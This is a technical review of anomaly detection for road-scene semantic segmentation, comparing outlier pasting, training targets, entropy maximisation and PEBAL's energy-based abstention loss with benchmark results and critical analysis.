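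Suppose a polygon containing some road and part of a shop window is pasted onto a road. If the road pixels score between 0.1 and 0.2 and the window pixels between 0.7 and 0.9, the best threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.7. SLEEG labels the pixels above the threshold as outliers, ignores those below it during training, and treats everything outside the polygons as normal. The scores are unreliable early in training, so for the first 6,000 of 40,000 steps SLEEG uses free energy from the existing segmentation network instead.

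There is some circularity in letting a detector choose its own training labels, but the choice helped:

| Source of outliers | Refined by score? | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | Road Anomaly AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void regions | No | 47.3% | 21.3% |
| Square patches | No | 45.7% | 18.2% |
| Square patches | Yes | 62.5% | 34.8% |
| Convex polygons | No | 61.9% | 35.9% |
| Convex polygons | Yes | 70.9% | 38.1% |

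Changing the pasted patches from squares to polygons raised AP by about 16 points on Lost and Found and 18 on Road Anomaly. Tu and colleagues think that with squares the network learns the shape of the patch, which doesn't help it detect real objects. This is good evidence that networks pick up accidental features of pasting. SLEEG takes both patch and background from Cityscapes, so the network can't rely on the different look of another dataset's photographs, but the patches still have hard edges.

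Tu and colleagues also trained the DenseHybrid detector with their patches instead of the external outlier dataset it normally uses. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, AP fell only from 63.8% to 60.5%, and they present the patches as a potential replacement for outlier data. But FPR95 tripled from 6.1% to 18.6%. That is a poor result for a car, which has to detect nearly every obstacle without constant false alarms.

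On the hidden Fishyscapes images, SLEEG had a higher AP than PEBAL on real obstacles (59.66% vs. 44.17%) but a much lower AP on the pasted objects of Static (68.93% vs. 92.38%). Tu and colleagues attribute SLEEG's lower score on Static to the resemblance between Static's objects and those in COCO and ADE20K. The two detectors use different segmentation networks, so the outlier source may not account for the whole difference. On Road Anomaly, PEBAL had a higher AP than SLEEG (45.10% vs. 38.1%).

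## Training targets for outlier pixels: an extra class, a second head or maximum uncertainty

Pasting gives each outlier pixel a label, but a network with one output for each of the 19 known classes has no output for that label. By 2019 researchers had tried four solutions: adding a 20th class for outliers, giving each known class its own yes-or-no score, adding a second output layer that only detects outliers, or keeping the 19 classes and training the network to give them all the same probability at outlier pixels.

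All four designs share most of the network, which computes a list of features at each pixel. They differ in the last layer, called the head, which turns the features into scores.

### The four losses

In the formulas below, $C$ is the number of known classes, $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ is its softmax probability. Each formula gives the loss at one outlier pixel.

With an extra class, the head has one more logit, $z_{C+1}$, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with "outlier" as the correct answer:

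$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{C+1}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C+1} e^{z_k}}$$

The classes compete for probability, so this loss pushes the outlier logit up and the logits of road, car and all the others down.

Yes-or-no scores remove the competition. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each logit into a probability of its own, and the probabilities no longer have to add up to one. The correct answer at an outlier pixel is "no" for every class:

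$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log\big(1-\sigma(z_c)\big)$$

A pixel is suspicious if even its highest-scoring class has a low probability.

A second head can be added beside the ordinary classifier to compute the probability $o$ that a pixel is an outlier. Its loss is $-\log o$ at outlier pixels and $-\log(1-o)$ at inlier pixels, while the classifier trains on inlier pixels only. Where $o$ exceeds a threshold, the outlier label replaces the class label. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, had already trained a detector to tell pixels of road scenes from pixels of ImageNet pictures.

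The last design adds no output. Its loss is the penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues used for whole images, the cross-entropy to equal probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c$$

The anomaly score is then a measure of the network's uncertainty, such as one minus the largest probability.

Training on outliers can make a network worse at labelling ordinary streets. With the extra class, the yes-or-no scores and the equal probabilities, the outlier loss directly changes the weights that compute the known-class logits. If a taxi from ImageNet is labelled as an outlier by mistake, the network learns to lower its score for car. A separate head only partially prevents this, because its loss doesn't change the classifier's own weights but does change the features that both heads use.

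### How the four designs compare

Bevandić and colleagues compared all four in 2019 on their WildDash test with pasted animals, using the same feature extractor, Vistas street scenes and pasted ImageNet objects for each. They repeated the comparison in 2021 on 50 random versions of the test.

| Design | AP (2019) | mIoU (2019) | AP (2021) | mIoU (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only, no outlier training | 6.01% | 49.07% | 5.0 ± 0.5% | 50.6% |
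| Extra class | 33.59% | 45.60% | 25.6 ± 5.5% | 46.2% |
| Yes-or-no score per class | 57.31% | 42.72% | 49.1 ± 5.6% | 43.4% |
| Equal probabilities | 41.72% | 46.69% | 33.8 ± 5.1% | 47.8% |
| Separate outlier head | 46.83% | 47.37% | 34.9 ± 6.8% | 47.9% |

Every kind of outlier training raised AP several-fold but reduced accuracy somewhat on the known classes. Using a separate yes-or-no score for each class gave the highest AP but lowered mIoU by six or seven points. Bevandić and colleagues attribute this drop to the lack of competition between classes, which a network needs to choose between, say, road and pavement.

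The network with a separate head lost two or three points of mIoU even though outlier pixels weren't used to train the classifier's weights, so the damage probably came through the shared features. Sharing features also greatly improves outlier detection. In the 2021 tests, a network trained only to detect outliers had an AP of 15.0%, less than half that of the two-headed network. Learning to distinguish classes such as road and car apparently produces features that also help distinguish them from outliers such as horses.

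In 2019, the separate head scored five points higher in AP than the equal-probability network. Bevandić and colleagues attributed the difference to the equal-probability network's false alarms at borders between classes, where two classes share the probability and the highest class probability drops. That network also wrongly flagged poles and distant trucks. The separate head made fewer such mistakes because it had trained on many ordinary borders labeled "inlier".

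Over 50 versions of the test the lead shrank to about one point, well within the spread, so AP gives no reason to prefer either design. They still fail in different ways. The separate head is more sensitive to domain shift. On overexposed WildDash images its mIoU dropped by 35%, against 24% for the equal-probability network, and on images with lens distortion by 22% against 7%, because the head tended to mark large parts of these pictures as outliers. (On underexposed images the equal-probability network did slightly worse.)

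Neither design did well on real obstacles in this early form. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the separate head had an AP of 13.2% and an FPR95 of 71.9%, and the equal-probability network had 9.5% and 44.2%. Both had trained on pasted patches of a single size, much larger than most of the obstacles.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of target matters less than the 2019 table implies. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained whole-image classifiers with three of the targets under the same conditions. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, FPR95 was 19.5% for equal probabilities, 19.3% for an extra class and 18.9% for a separate head with shared features. The extra class did about as well as the others here, although it had the lowest AP in Bevandić and colleagues' comparison. Classifying whole images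 involves no borders between classes, though, so this test leaves out one of the main difficulties of street scenes.

In *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024), Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka tested three designs on real obstacles with a single segmentation network. Their training outliers were void pixels from Cityscapes, not pasted objects. On the road region of Lost and Found, average precision was 70.21% for equal probabilities, 73.24% for a separate head and 69.86% for yes-or-no scores.

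They then used a property that only yes-or-no scores have, which is that one pixel can carry two labels. They added a class called "object". A car pixel is both "car" and "object", a road pixel is only "road", and an obstacle pixel is only "object". With $p^o$ as the probability of "object" and $p_k$ as that of known class $k$, the anomaly score is

$$S = p^o \prod_{k=1}^{C} (1-p_k).$$

If a crate scores 0.9 for object, 0.2 for road and almost nothing for the other classes, its anomaly score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. An oddly stained patch of tarmac might score only 0.3 for road, which would look anomalous by itself, but if it scores 0.05 for object, its anomaly score is just 0.05 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.035.

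| Yes-or-no scores | Outlier pixels in training? | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | No | 33.96% | 29.49% |
| Known classes only | Yes | 69.86% | 18.18% |
| With "object" | No | 81.50% | 3.92% |
| With "object" | Yes | 87.74% | 1.17% |

The "object" label raised AP more than the outlier pixels did, and it can be trained without outliers, using ordinary cars, people and signs as examples. The advantage is smaller when the test covers the whole frame. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, adding "object" to the network trained with outliers left AP at about 49% but lowered FPR95 from 37.25% to 24.63%.

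### Why equal probabilities mean maximum entropy

Papers often call the equal-probability target entropy maximisation. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes:

$$E(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability. The training loss is a different formula, but Chan and colleagues prove that both have their best value at the same point. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since $-\log$ is convex and the probabilities sum to one,

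$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c \;\ge\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{C}\sum_c p_c\Big) = \log C.$$

For the entropy, the logarithm is concave and the inequality runs the other way:

$$E(p) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{1}{p_c} \;\le\; \log\Big(\sum_c p_c\,\frac{1}{p_c}\Big) = \log C.$$

Equality holds in both cases only when every class has probability $1/C$, so this distribution alone minimizes the loss and maximizes the entropy.

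Take a pixel on a pasted sofa that the network considers 97% road, with the other 3% spread evenly over 18 classes, or about 0.17% each. Its entropy is 0.22. Dividing by the largest possible value, $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, gives a normalised entropy of 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sofa looks like an ordinary piece of road. The outlier loss is

$$\frac{1}{19}(0.03) + \frac{18}{19}(6.40) \approx 6.06,$$

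against a minimum of 2.94. Nearly all of it comes from the 18 neglected classes, because the logarithm penalises probabilities near zero severely.

The two quantities have the same optimum but different slopes, which makes the loss a better training target than the entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to the road logit is $p_{\text{road}} - 1/19$, or 0.92 for this pixel. If training maximised the entropy directly, the slope would be only 0.19. At a road probability of 99.99%, the slope would be 0.95 for the loss and about 0.001 for the entropy, so maximising the entropy directly would hardly correct the pixels where the network is most confidently wrong.

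### Entropy training on whole COCO images

Chan and colleagues applied this loss to whole COCO images, without pasting. Their objective has the same two terms as outlier exposure, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ on the outlier loss. For their main network, DeepLabv3+, they set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the outlier loss has nine times the weight of the ordinary one. They also retrained a weaker network, DualGCNNet, with $\lambda$ set to 0.25. They used normalised entropy as the anomaly score both before and after retraining.

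| Network | Test set | AP before | AP after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Lost and Found | 46% | 76% | 35% | 9% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes Static (public) | 28% | 81% | 18% | 5% |
| DualGCNNet | Lost and Found | 36% | 51% | 30% | 12% |
| DualGCNNet | Fishyscapes Static (public) | 7% | 38% | 46% | 21% |

The mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 90% to 89% for DeepLabv3+ and from 80% to 76% for DualGCNNet. DualGCNNet, the weaker network, also gained less.

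Training with this loss raised DeepLabv3+'s median normalised entropy on obstacle pixels in Lost and Found from 0.29 to 0.59. This is still far from the loss's target of 1.0, but it is enough to separate many of the obstacles from the road, because most road pixels have an entropy close to zero.

The rerun by Runtas and Petković came within a point of this AP on Lost and Found but was 17 points lower on Static. The gain on real obstacles therefore looks reproducible, but the size of the gain on pasted ones seems to vary between training runs.

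### Uncertain pixels that are not outliers

Tian and colleagues object to using uncertainty as the anomaly score. A network is uncertain near the boundary between two classes, but an unfamiliar object need not be near any boundary, as with the crate that looks 93% like road. Many pixels near a boundary are hard inliers, which belong to ordinary things but are difficult to classify. Tian and colleagues add that training for high uncertainty on outliers can make the network less certain about everything else. They show example images in which Chan and colleagues' network gives high anomaly scores to trees and bushes.

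A theorem by Bitterwolf and colleagues explains part of the problem. Suppose a pixel is an inlier with probability $r$ and, if it is one, belongs to class $c$ with probability $q_c$. A perfectly trained equal-probability network then outputs

$$p_c = r\,q_c + \frac{1-r}{C}.$$

The largest class probability combines doubt about whether a pixel is an outlier with doubt about which class it belongs to. A pixel that is certainly an inlier but equally likely to be building or sky has a largest probability of 0.50. A pixel that is certainly road if it is an inlier, but has a 50% chance of being an outlier, has a largest probability of 0.53. A detector that uses the largest probability would therefore give the harmless border between building and sky a higher anomaly score than the possible outlier, and further training would not change that.

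Entropy handles this example better. The border pixel has a normalised entropy of 0.24 and the possible outlier 0.70, because the outlier target spreads probability over all 19 classes, while the border pixel's probability is split between only two. But an ordinary pixel has an entropy of 0.71 if the network splits its probability evenly among eight classes, which could happen in a dark, blurred corner of a scene.

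Chan and colleagues report that retraining made their networks more certain about known classes. The median normalised entropy of road pixels in Lost and Found fell from 0.02 to 0.01. This does not address the complaint about trees, since the test covers only the road and the obstacles on it. Their results on full Cityscapes frames are more relevant. Labelling every pixel with a normalised entropy above 0.2 as an outlier lowers mIoU on the known classes by five points with the original network and by three with the retrained one. However, the networks were trained on scenes of this kind, and hard inliers are likely to be more common elsewhere.

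False alarms remain a problem even on the road. Chan and colleagues also counted objects in Lost and Found, treating one as found if the detector flagged even a single pixel of it:

| Network | Entropy threshold | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 |
| Retrained | 0.6 | 327 | 613 |
| Retrained | 0.7 | 135 | 879 |

At a fixed threshold, retraining doubled the number of false detections. With a higher threshold, the retrained network made fewer false detections and missed fewer objects than the original, which supports Chan and colleagues, but it still missed more than half of the objects. At lower thresholds there are thousands of false detections, and Chan and colleagues use a second classifier to remove them.

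Bevandić and colleagues kept uncertainty as one of two signals. In 2021 they multiplied the output of the separate head by the classifier's uncertainty:

$$o \cdot \big(1 - \max_c p_c\big)$$

A border pixel may have high uncertainty, but the outlier head gives it a low $o$, so the product stays small. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, this raised AP from 36.9% to 45.7%, but it also raised FPR95 from 20.0% to 24.0%. They attribute the gain to the small size of the obstacles, because softmax uncertainty acts much like an edge detector and most of a small object's pixels lie near its edge.

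The product also has a drawback, because an outlier must now score high on both factors. If the outlier head gives the 93% crate an $o$ of 0.9, the product is only 0.06. This may be why the combination raised FPR95 from 2.4% to 10.3% on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are larger.

Bitterwolf and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining the two signals when nobody knows what future outliers will look like. A detector that has only learned to recognise its training outliers may fail on very different ones, but the classifier's uncertainty may still reveal them. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić applied this principle in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (2024). They returned to the extra class and combined its probability with uncertainty over the known classes. In *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation*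 (2023), Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić reduced the false alarms at borders in another way, by computing uncertainty from predictions for whole regions instead of single pixels.

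## PEBAL: energy-based training with an abstention class for each pixel

Training for equal probabilities makes a network unsure about an outlier, but Tian and colleagues wanted the network to decline to classify it at all. Their detector, PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning), adds a 20th output for pasted objects, as the extra-class design does, but trains it with a loss based on gambling. PEBAL also directly trains the free energy of the 19 known classes and uses that energy as its anomaly score.

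### The Deep Gamblers loss

Abstention learning lets a classifier decline to answer, at a price. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, set the price by analogy with a horse race. A gambler divides some money among $m$ horses and may keep part of it in reserve. A stake on the winner pays back $o$ times its value, stakes on the other horses pay nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. In the classifier, the probabilities are the stakes, the correct class $y$ is the winner, and an extra output $m+1$ is the reserve. Maximising the log of the money left after the race is equivalent to minimising

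$$-\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{m+1}}{o}\Big).$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier is given a blurred photograph of a cat, and $o$ is 2.2. If it assigns 10% to "cat" and 80% to the reserve, the loss is $-\log(0.10 + 0.80/2.2)$, or 0.77. Ordinary cross-entropy would be 2.30 for the same 10%. The reserve reduces the loss on examples that the classifier cannot get right, but a confident correct answer still has the lowest loss.

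A higher $o$ makes abstaining less attractive. Liu and colleagues prove that only values between 1 and $m$ give the gambler a real choice. Below 1, keeping the money is always better than betting it. Above $m$, spreading the reserve evenly over all the horses always returns more than the stake, so the gambler has no reason to keep any money.

Their best CIFAR-10 classifier used an $o$ of 2.2. When it skipped the 10% of test images with the highest abstention scores, it mislabelled 2.19% of the rest. Using the largest softmax probability to decide which images to skip gave an error of 2.89%. But with $o$ below 6.3, the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to abstain on every image unless it first trained for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy.

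These classifiers had no outliers in training, so they learned to abstain only from images that were hard to classify. In one toy experiment with points on a plane, the network also rejected a distant cluster absent from its training data, about as readily as points on the border between the two training clusters. Entropy-based rejection removed the distant cluster only after most of the ordinary points. This was encouraging for anomaly detection, but the experiment was much simpler than a street scene.

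### One penalty for two million pixels

Liu and colleagues chose a single $o$ for each dataset by trying values on a validation set. Tian and colleagues call $o$ a penalty and argue that one value cannot suit every pixel of a street scene. Pixels differ with the size and distance of the object they belong to, and with whether they lie at its edge or its centre. A penalty low enough to let the network abstain on a distant crate would also make it easy to abstain along the blurred edge of every pole. The problem is smaller with a dataset like CIFAR-10, where each example is a whole image of one main object.

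PEBAL therefore gives each pixel its own penalty, which it computes from the pixel's free energy.

### Free energy at a pixel

The free energy of a pixel uses only the logits of the $C$ known classes:

$$E = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}$$

The name comes from thermodynamics. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) motivates the score using the joint probability of an input and a class. If $e^{z_c}$ is proportional to that joint probability, then its sum over the classes is proportional to the probability of the input, and the free energy is minus the log of the input's probability, plus a constant. On this reading, a pixel with high free energy is one to which the network assigns a low probability.

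Ordinary training only partly supports that reading. Cross-entropy, like softmax, doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so the loss doesn't force that level to track how common a pixel is, although in practice the level often does so to some extent.

Most of the energy score's benefit in practice seems to come from the largest logit, although Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, credit the score with reducing overconfidence because it uses the logits of all classes. The negative of the free energy always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\ln 19$ (about 2.94). For the crate that looks 93% like road, free energy (−8.07) is almost the same as the negative of the largest logit (−8). Using the same network without outlier training, Tian and colleagues measured an AP on Lost and Found of 38.20% for the largest softmax probability, 65.45% for the largest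 logit and 66.37% for free energy.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced free energy both as a score for trained classifiers and as something to train. The training adds two margin losses, which are zero once an example is on the right side of a threshold:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = \max(0,\, E - m_{\text{in}})^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

Inliers add to the loss if their free energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers if theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with outlier exposure, which trains for equal probabilities and does not act directly on the energy gap. A pixel whose 19 logits are all 5.06 has equal class probabilities, so it meets the outlier exposure target, but its free energy is −8.0, nearly the same as the crate's.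 The margin loss would still push those logits down.

### The PEBAL loss, term by term

PEBAL trains on untouched Cityscapes scenes and on scenes with pasted objects, and adds up three terms for both:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pal}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{ebm}} + \ell_{\text{reg}}$$

The first is the abstention loss, the second contains the margin losses, and the third makes the energy map smoother.

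**The abstention loss.** At a pixel with correct label $y$ and penalty $a$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{pal}} = -\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{C+1}}{a}\Big).$$

Tian and colleagues print this formula with logits in place of the two probabilities. They cannot mean this literally, because logits can be negative and the log of a negative number is undefined. The loss they adapted uses softmax probabilities in both places, and Liu and colleagues' proof about the useful range of $o$ relies on those probabilities adding up to one. With probabilities restored, the formula is the Deep Gamblers loss with a penalty that varies by pixel.

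**The penalty.** It is the square of the free energy:

$$a = (-E)^2$$

A familiar pixel with a free energy of −12 has a penalty of 144, and a less familiar one at −6 has a penalty of 36. Squaring makes the penalty positive, but the formula then depends on free energy staying below zero. At a free energy of zero, the loss would divide by zero, and at +6, where every known class scores very badly, the penalty would be 36 again.

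Suppose two pixels of ordinary pavement have these energies, one each, and the network assigns both a probability of 5% for pavement, 90% for abstention and 5% for all other classes combined.

| | Free energy −12 | Free energy −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 144 | 36 |
| What the 90% adds inside the log | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Loss | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| Loss if abstention had 100% | 4.97 | 3.58 |
| Pavement's share of known-class probability below which training increases abstention | 0.7% | 2.8% |

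With no credit for abstaining, the loss would be 3.00 at both pixels, so abstaining lowers it a little at −6 and hardly at all at −12.

The last row follows from the slope of the loss. If the penalty is treated as a constant, a training step raises the abstention logit on a street pixel only when

$$\frac{p_y}{1-p_{C+1}} < \frac{1}{a}.$$

If pavement had 2% of the known-class probability, training would increase abstention at the pixel with energy −6 and reduce it at the pixel with energy −12. Tian and colleagues describe this adaptive behaviour, but both thresholds are very strict. With Liu and colleagues' $o$ of 2.2, the threshold is 45%. Even a network that divided its known-class probability evenly would give pavement 5.3%, which is too high for training to increase abstention under either PEBAL penalty.

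Both penalties are also above 19, the number of known classes. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, a gambler in a 19-horse race with a fixed payoff of 36 or 144 would never keep a reserve. A PEBAL penalty falls into the useful range only if free energy rises above about −4.4. PEBAL therefore learns to abstain mainly because pasted pixels carry the abstention class as their label, rather than from examples that are too difficult to classify, as in the original method.

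At a pasted pixel, $y$ is the abstention class itself, and the loss becomes

$$-\log p_{C+1} - \log\Big(1+\frac{1}{a}\Big).$$

The left part is ordinary cross-entropy for an extra class. The right part does not depend on the probabilities, and is 0.007 when the penalty is 144 and 0.027 when it is 36. Tian and colleagues say the low penalty encourages the network to abstain on outliers, but in this formula that encouragement comes almost entirely from the label. The penalty mainly affects the loss on street pixels, lowering it for those that look unfamiliar.

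PEBAL's margin losses set $m_{\text{in}}$ to −12 and $m_{\text{out}}$ to −6. A street pixel with a free energy of −10 adds $(-10+12)^2 = 4$ to the loss before weighting. If the crate is a pasted object, its energy of −8.07 adds $(-6+8.07)^2$, or about 4.3, and this shrinks to zero as its logits fall and its energy rises to −6. The printed formula sums the outlier margin loss over every pixel of a pasted scene, which would also push up the energy of the street around the object, but the description makes clear that the loss is meant for the outlier pixels.

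The margin losses do not depend on which known class is correct. Lowering the free energy of a street pixel raises its largest logit most, so if the network has mistaken pavement for road, the inlier margin loss strengthens "road". PEBAL relies on the abstention loss to teach the network to choose between classes.

**Smoothness and sparsity.** The last term is

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \beta_1 \,|E - E_{\mathcal{N}}| + \beta_2\, |E|,$$

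where $E_{\mathcal{N}}$ stands for the energy of neighbouring pixels in the horizontal and vertical directions. The smoothness part penalises isolated jumps, because the neighbours of an outlier pixel are usually outliers too. Its weight $\beta_1$ is 0.0005, so a jump from −12 to −6 between neighbours costs 0.003.

The sparsity term is meant to reflect the rarity of anomalies, but as printed it is smallest when free energy is zero. Free energies are normally negative here, so the term pushes them up, towards the anomalous end of the scale. Its weight is only 0.000003, so it probably has little effect.

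### Free energy replaces the abstention class at test time

After training, PEBAL scores anomalies by the free energy of the 19 known classes. This score leaves out the 20th logit, which is the abstention output.

The abstention loss can therefore fall almost to its minimum without improving the score. Suppose the network gives the pasted crate an abstention logit of 12 and leaves its other logits unchanged. Abstention then has a probability of 98%, so the abstention loss is almost as low as it can get. But the free energy is still −8.07, so the crate looks no more anomalous than before. Early in training, the abstention loss also lowers the crate's road logit, but this effect weakens as the abstention logit grows larger than the others. The outlier margin loss keeps raising the free energy until it reaches −6.

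Deep Gamblers does use the abstention output. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a decision rule for it that accepts the classifier's answer if $o$ times the largest known-class probability exceeds the abstention probability. The rule would not work well with PEBAL's large penalties. In the example, the crate's penalty of 65 times its road probability of 1.8% is 1.17. This exceeds the abstention probability of 0.98, so the rule would accept "road".

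Liu and colleagues argue that their loss helps mainly because the network learns better internal features with it, rather than because of the rejection score. In principle, this could justify discarding the score. But PEBAL leaves most of the network unchanged, so it has little room to gain from better features.

### Training recipe and cost

Tian and colleagues retrain only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters, of a DeepLabv3+ network already trained on street scenes. They train for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 images per batch. AnomalyMix pastes objects from 297 randomly chosen COCO images into Cityscapes scenes.

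They timed PEBAL on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card against Chan and colleagues' entropy training and SynBoost, a detector that generates an image from the label map and compares it with the original:

| | Trainable parameters | Training time per epoch | Time per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 1.3 million | 12 minutes | 0.55 s |
| Entropy training on whole COCO images | 137.1 million | 26 minutes | 0.85 s |
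| SynBoost | 157.3 million | 33 minutes | 1.95 s |

PEBAL trains less than 1% as many parameters as the entropy method, but an epoch still takes almost half as long because every image has to pass through the whole network. Twenty epochs of PEBAL take about four hours. Chan and colleagues needed only four epochs, which would take less than two hours at 26 minutes each, so PEBAL's shorter epochs do not necessarily mean a shorter run.

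At test time, PEBAL adds only the free energy calculation to an ordinary pass through the network. Processing an image still takes 0.55 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7.6 metres. Tian and colleagues present the timings as evidence that PEBAL is practical for self-driving systems, but on the hardware they used, it would first need a faster segmentation network.

The margin weight is also slightly unclear. The main text sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, but in the supplement the headline AP on Lost and Found, 78.29%, is for $\lambda = 0.01$, and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 77.15%. The main text mentions a further weight of 0.1 on the margin losses, which may explain the difference, since the product of the two weights is 0.01.

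### Do the parts reinforce each other?

Tian and colleagues claim that the abstention and margin losses are mutually beneficial. They argue that the abstention loss precisely separates inliers from the training outliers but may overfit to those outliers, while the margin losses generalise better but give a weaker separation. Their main evidence is a comparison on Lost and Found. The top row below comes from their tests of existing scores, and the methods in the other rows all train on COCO objects with AnomalyMix.

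| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier training, free energy as the score | 66.37% | 15.69% |
| Extra class with entropy maximisation (their baseline) | 69.02% | 8.03% |
| Margin losses only | 70.24% | 8.92% |
| Abstention loss only, one fixed penalty | 72.73% | 3.81% |
| Both, with the penalty set by free energy | 77.19% | 1.19% |
| Both, plus smoothness and sparsity | 78.29% | 0.81% |

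Combining the abstention loss with the margin losses works clearly better than using either alone. AP is 4.5 points higher than with only the abstention loss and 7 points higher than with only the margin losses, and FPR95 is less than a third of the lower of their two values. These gains don't show that the two parts reinforce each other, because each could improve the detector independently.

A fairer test starts from the network with no outlier training. The margin losses alone raise its AP by 3.9 points, and the abstention loss alone raises it by 6.4. If these gains added up, the combination would reach 76.6%, and it reaches 77.2%. The difference of 0.6 points is too small to count as evidence that the losses help more together than separately, especially since the table doesn't report variation between training runs.

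The FPR95 results support the claim better. The margin losses alone remove 43% of the false alarms, and the abstention loss alone removes 76%. If each removed the same share when combined with the other, FPR95 would be about 2.2%, but the measured value is 1.2%. This suggests that the losses reinforce each other somewhat, although this evidence too comes from one set of results.

The comparison also cannot show whether the adaptive penalty helps, so it does not directly support the argument that each pixel needs its own penalty. The combined version adds the margin losses to the abstention loss, but it also replaces the fixed penalty with squared free energy. The table has no run with both losses and a fixed penalty, which would separate the effects of these two changes.

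Indirect evidence suggests that the exact penalty matters little. Tian and colleagues varied $m_{\text{in}}$ between −12 and −22 and $m_{\text{out}}$ between −2 and −8, so the penalty ranged from 144 to 484 at the inlier margin and from 4 to 64 at the outlier margin. AP on Lost and Found stayed between 76.9% and 78.3%, and FPR95 between 0.8% and 1.3%. Both would probably have varied more if the method depended on a finely adjusted penalty. These results make the margins easier to choose, but they also make the 1.1-point gain in AP from smoothness and sparsity hard to distinguish from the effect of changing other settings.

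Lost and Found scores only the road, where a single fixed penalty may be good enough. The argument for adaptive penalties is stronger for full scenes, which include poles, trees and distant objects. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the abstention loss with a fixed penalty reached an AP of 31.34%, compared with 58.81% for the full method. That gap is much larger than on the road alone, but again the margin losses and the regularisation changed along with the penalty.

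### Later changes to energy training

In PEBAL's outlier margin loss, two pasted pixels with the same free energy add the same amount to the loss, whichever known classes the network mistakes them for. The balanced energy loss, introduced in 2023, changes this because some mistakes are far more common than others. Before outlier training, a network assigns many pasted pixels to a few of the known classes and hardly any to others.

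The balanced loss estimates how often the network assigns outlier data to each known class, then regularises pixels more heavily if they resemble the classes it assigns most often. Suppose a network mistakes 40% of pasted pixels for vegetation and 1% for bicycles. The loss would then push an outlier that looks like vegetation harder towards high free energy than one that looks like a bicycle. PEBAL's penalty also varies from pixel to pixel, but it depends on how unfamiliar a pixel looks and acts mainly on the street pixels, whereas the balanced loss changes how outliers are treated.

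A crate that the network mistakes for road is more dangerous than one it mistakes for a parked car, since a vehicle would at least avoid a parked car. But the balanced loss pushes harder on the crate mistaken for road only if that mistake is common among the training outliers, which depends on the objects in the outlier source.

Recent work has also changed how researchers choose the margins. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) lists both margins and the weight of the energy loss as settings that need tuning. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on whole images of plant disease, derives its margins from the energies that the trained classifier gives to normal and outlier validation images before fine-tuning, rather than copying them from earlier work.

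Setting the margins from measured energies would be a sensible precaution for street scenes, because two networks with identical class probabilities can have very different free energies. If one network's street pixels were typically at −20 and its pasted pixels at −14, a PEBAL inlier margin of −12 would have no effect on most of the street, and training would have to raise the outliers by 8 to reach the outlier margin of −6. If another network's street pixels were at −5 and its pasted pixels at −3, the outliers would already satisfy their margin, and training would only have to lower the street pixels' energies. PEBAL's stable results across different margins suggest that fine-tuning can compensate for much of this difference, but Tian and colleagues report that test only on Lost and Found. Measured margins also require outlier validation images, and margins fitted to pasted objects may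 suit real obstacles less well.

*Uncertainty and Energy Based Loss Guided Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Thakur and Kurmi, 2025) also uses an energy loss, combining it with an estimate of the noise at each pixel to train segmentation networks when only some of the images have labels. The aim is to label known classes more accurately, so the results do not show whether the loss would help a network detect an unfamiliar object such as a crate.

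## Adding an outlier module beside the segmentation network

Training on pasted outliers usually makes a network slightly worse at labelling ordinary streets. Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 1.6 points of mIoU from entropy training and 2.5 points from RbA, which flags pixels that every known class rejects. The abstract of *RbA*, however, reports no loss on the known classes from fine-tuning with outliers. Shoeb and colleagues also fine-tuned a stronger network based on DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled photographs. It lost about 2 points, but its AP on Lost and Found NoKnown rose from 36.9% to 85.4%.

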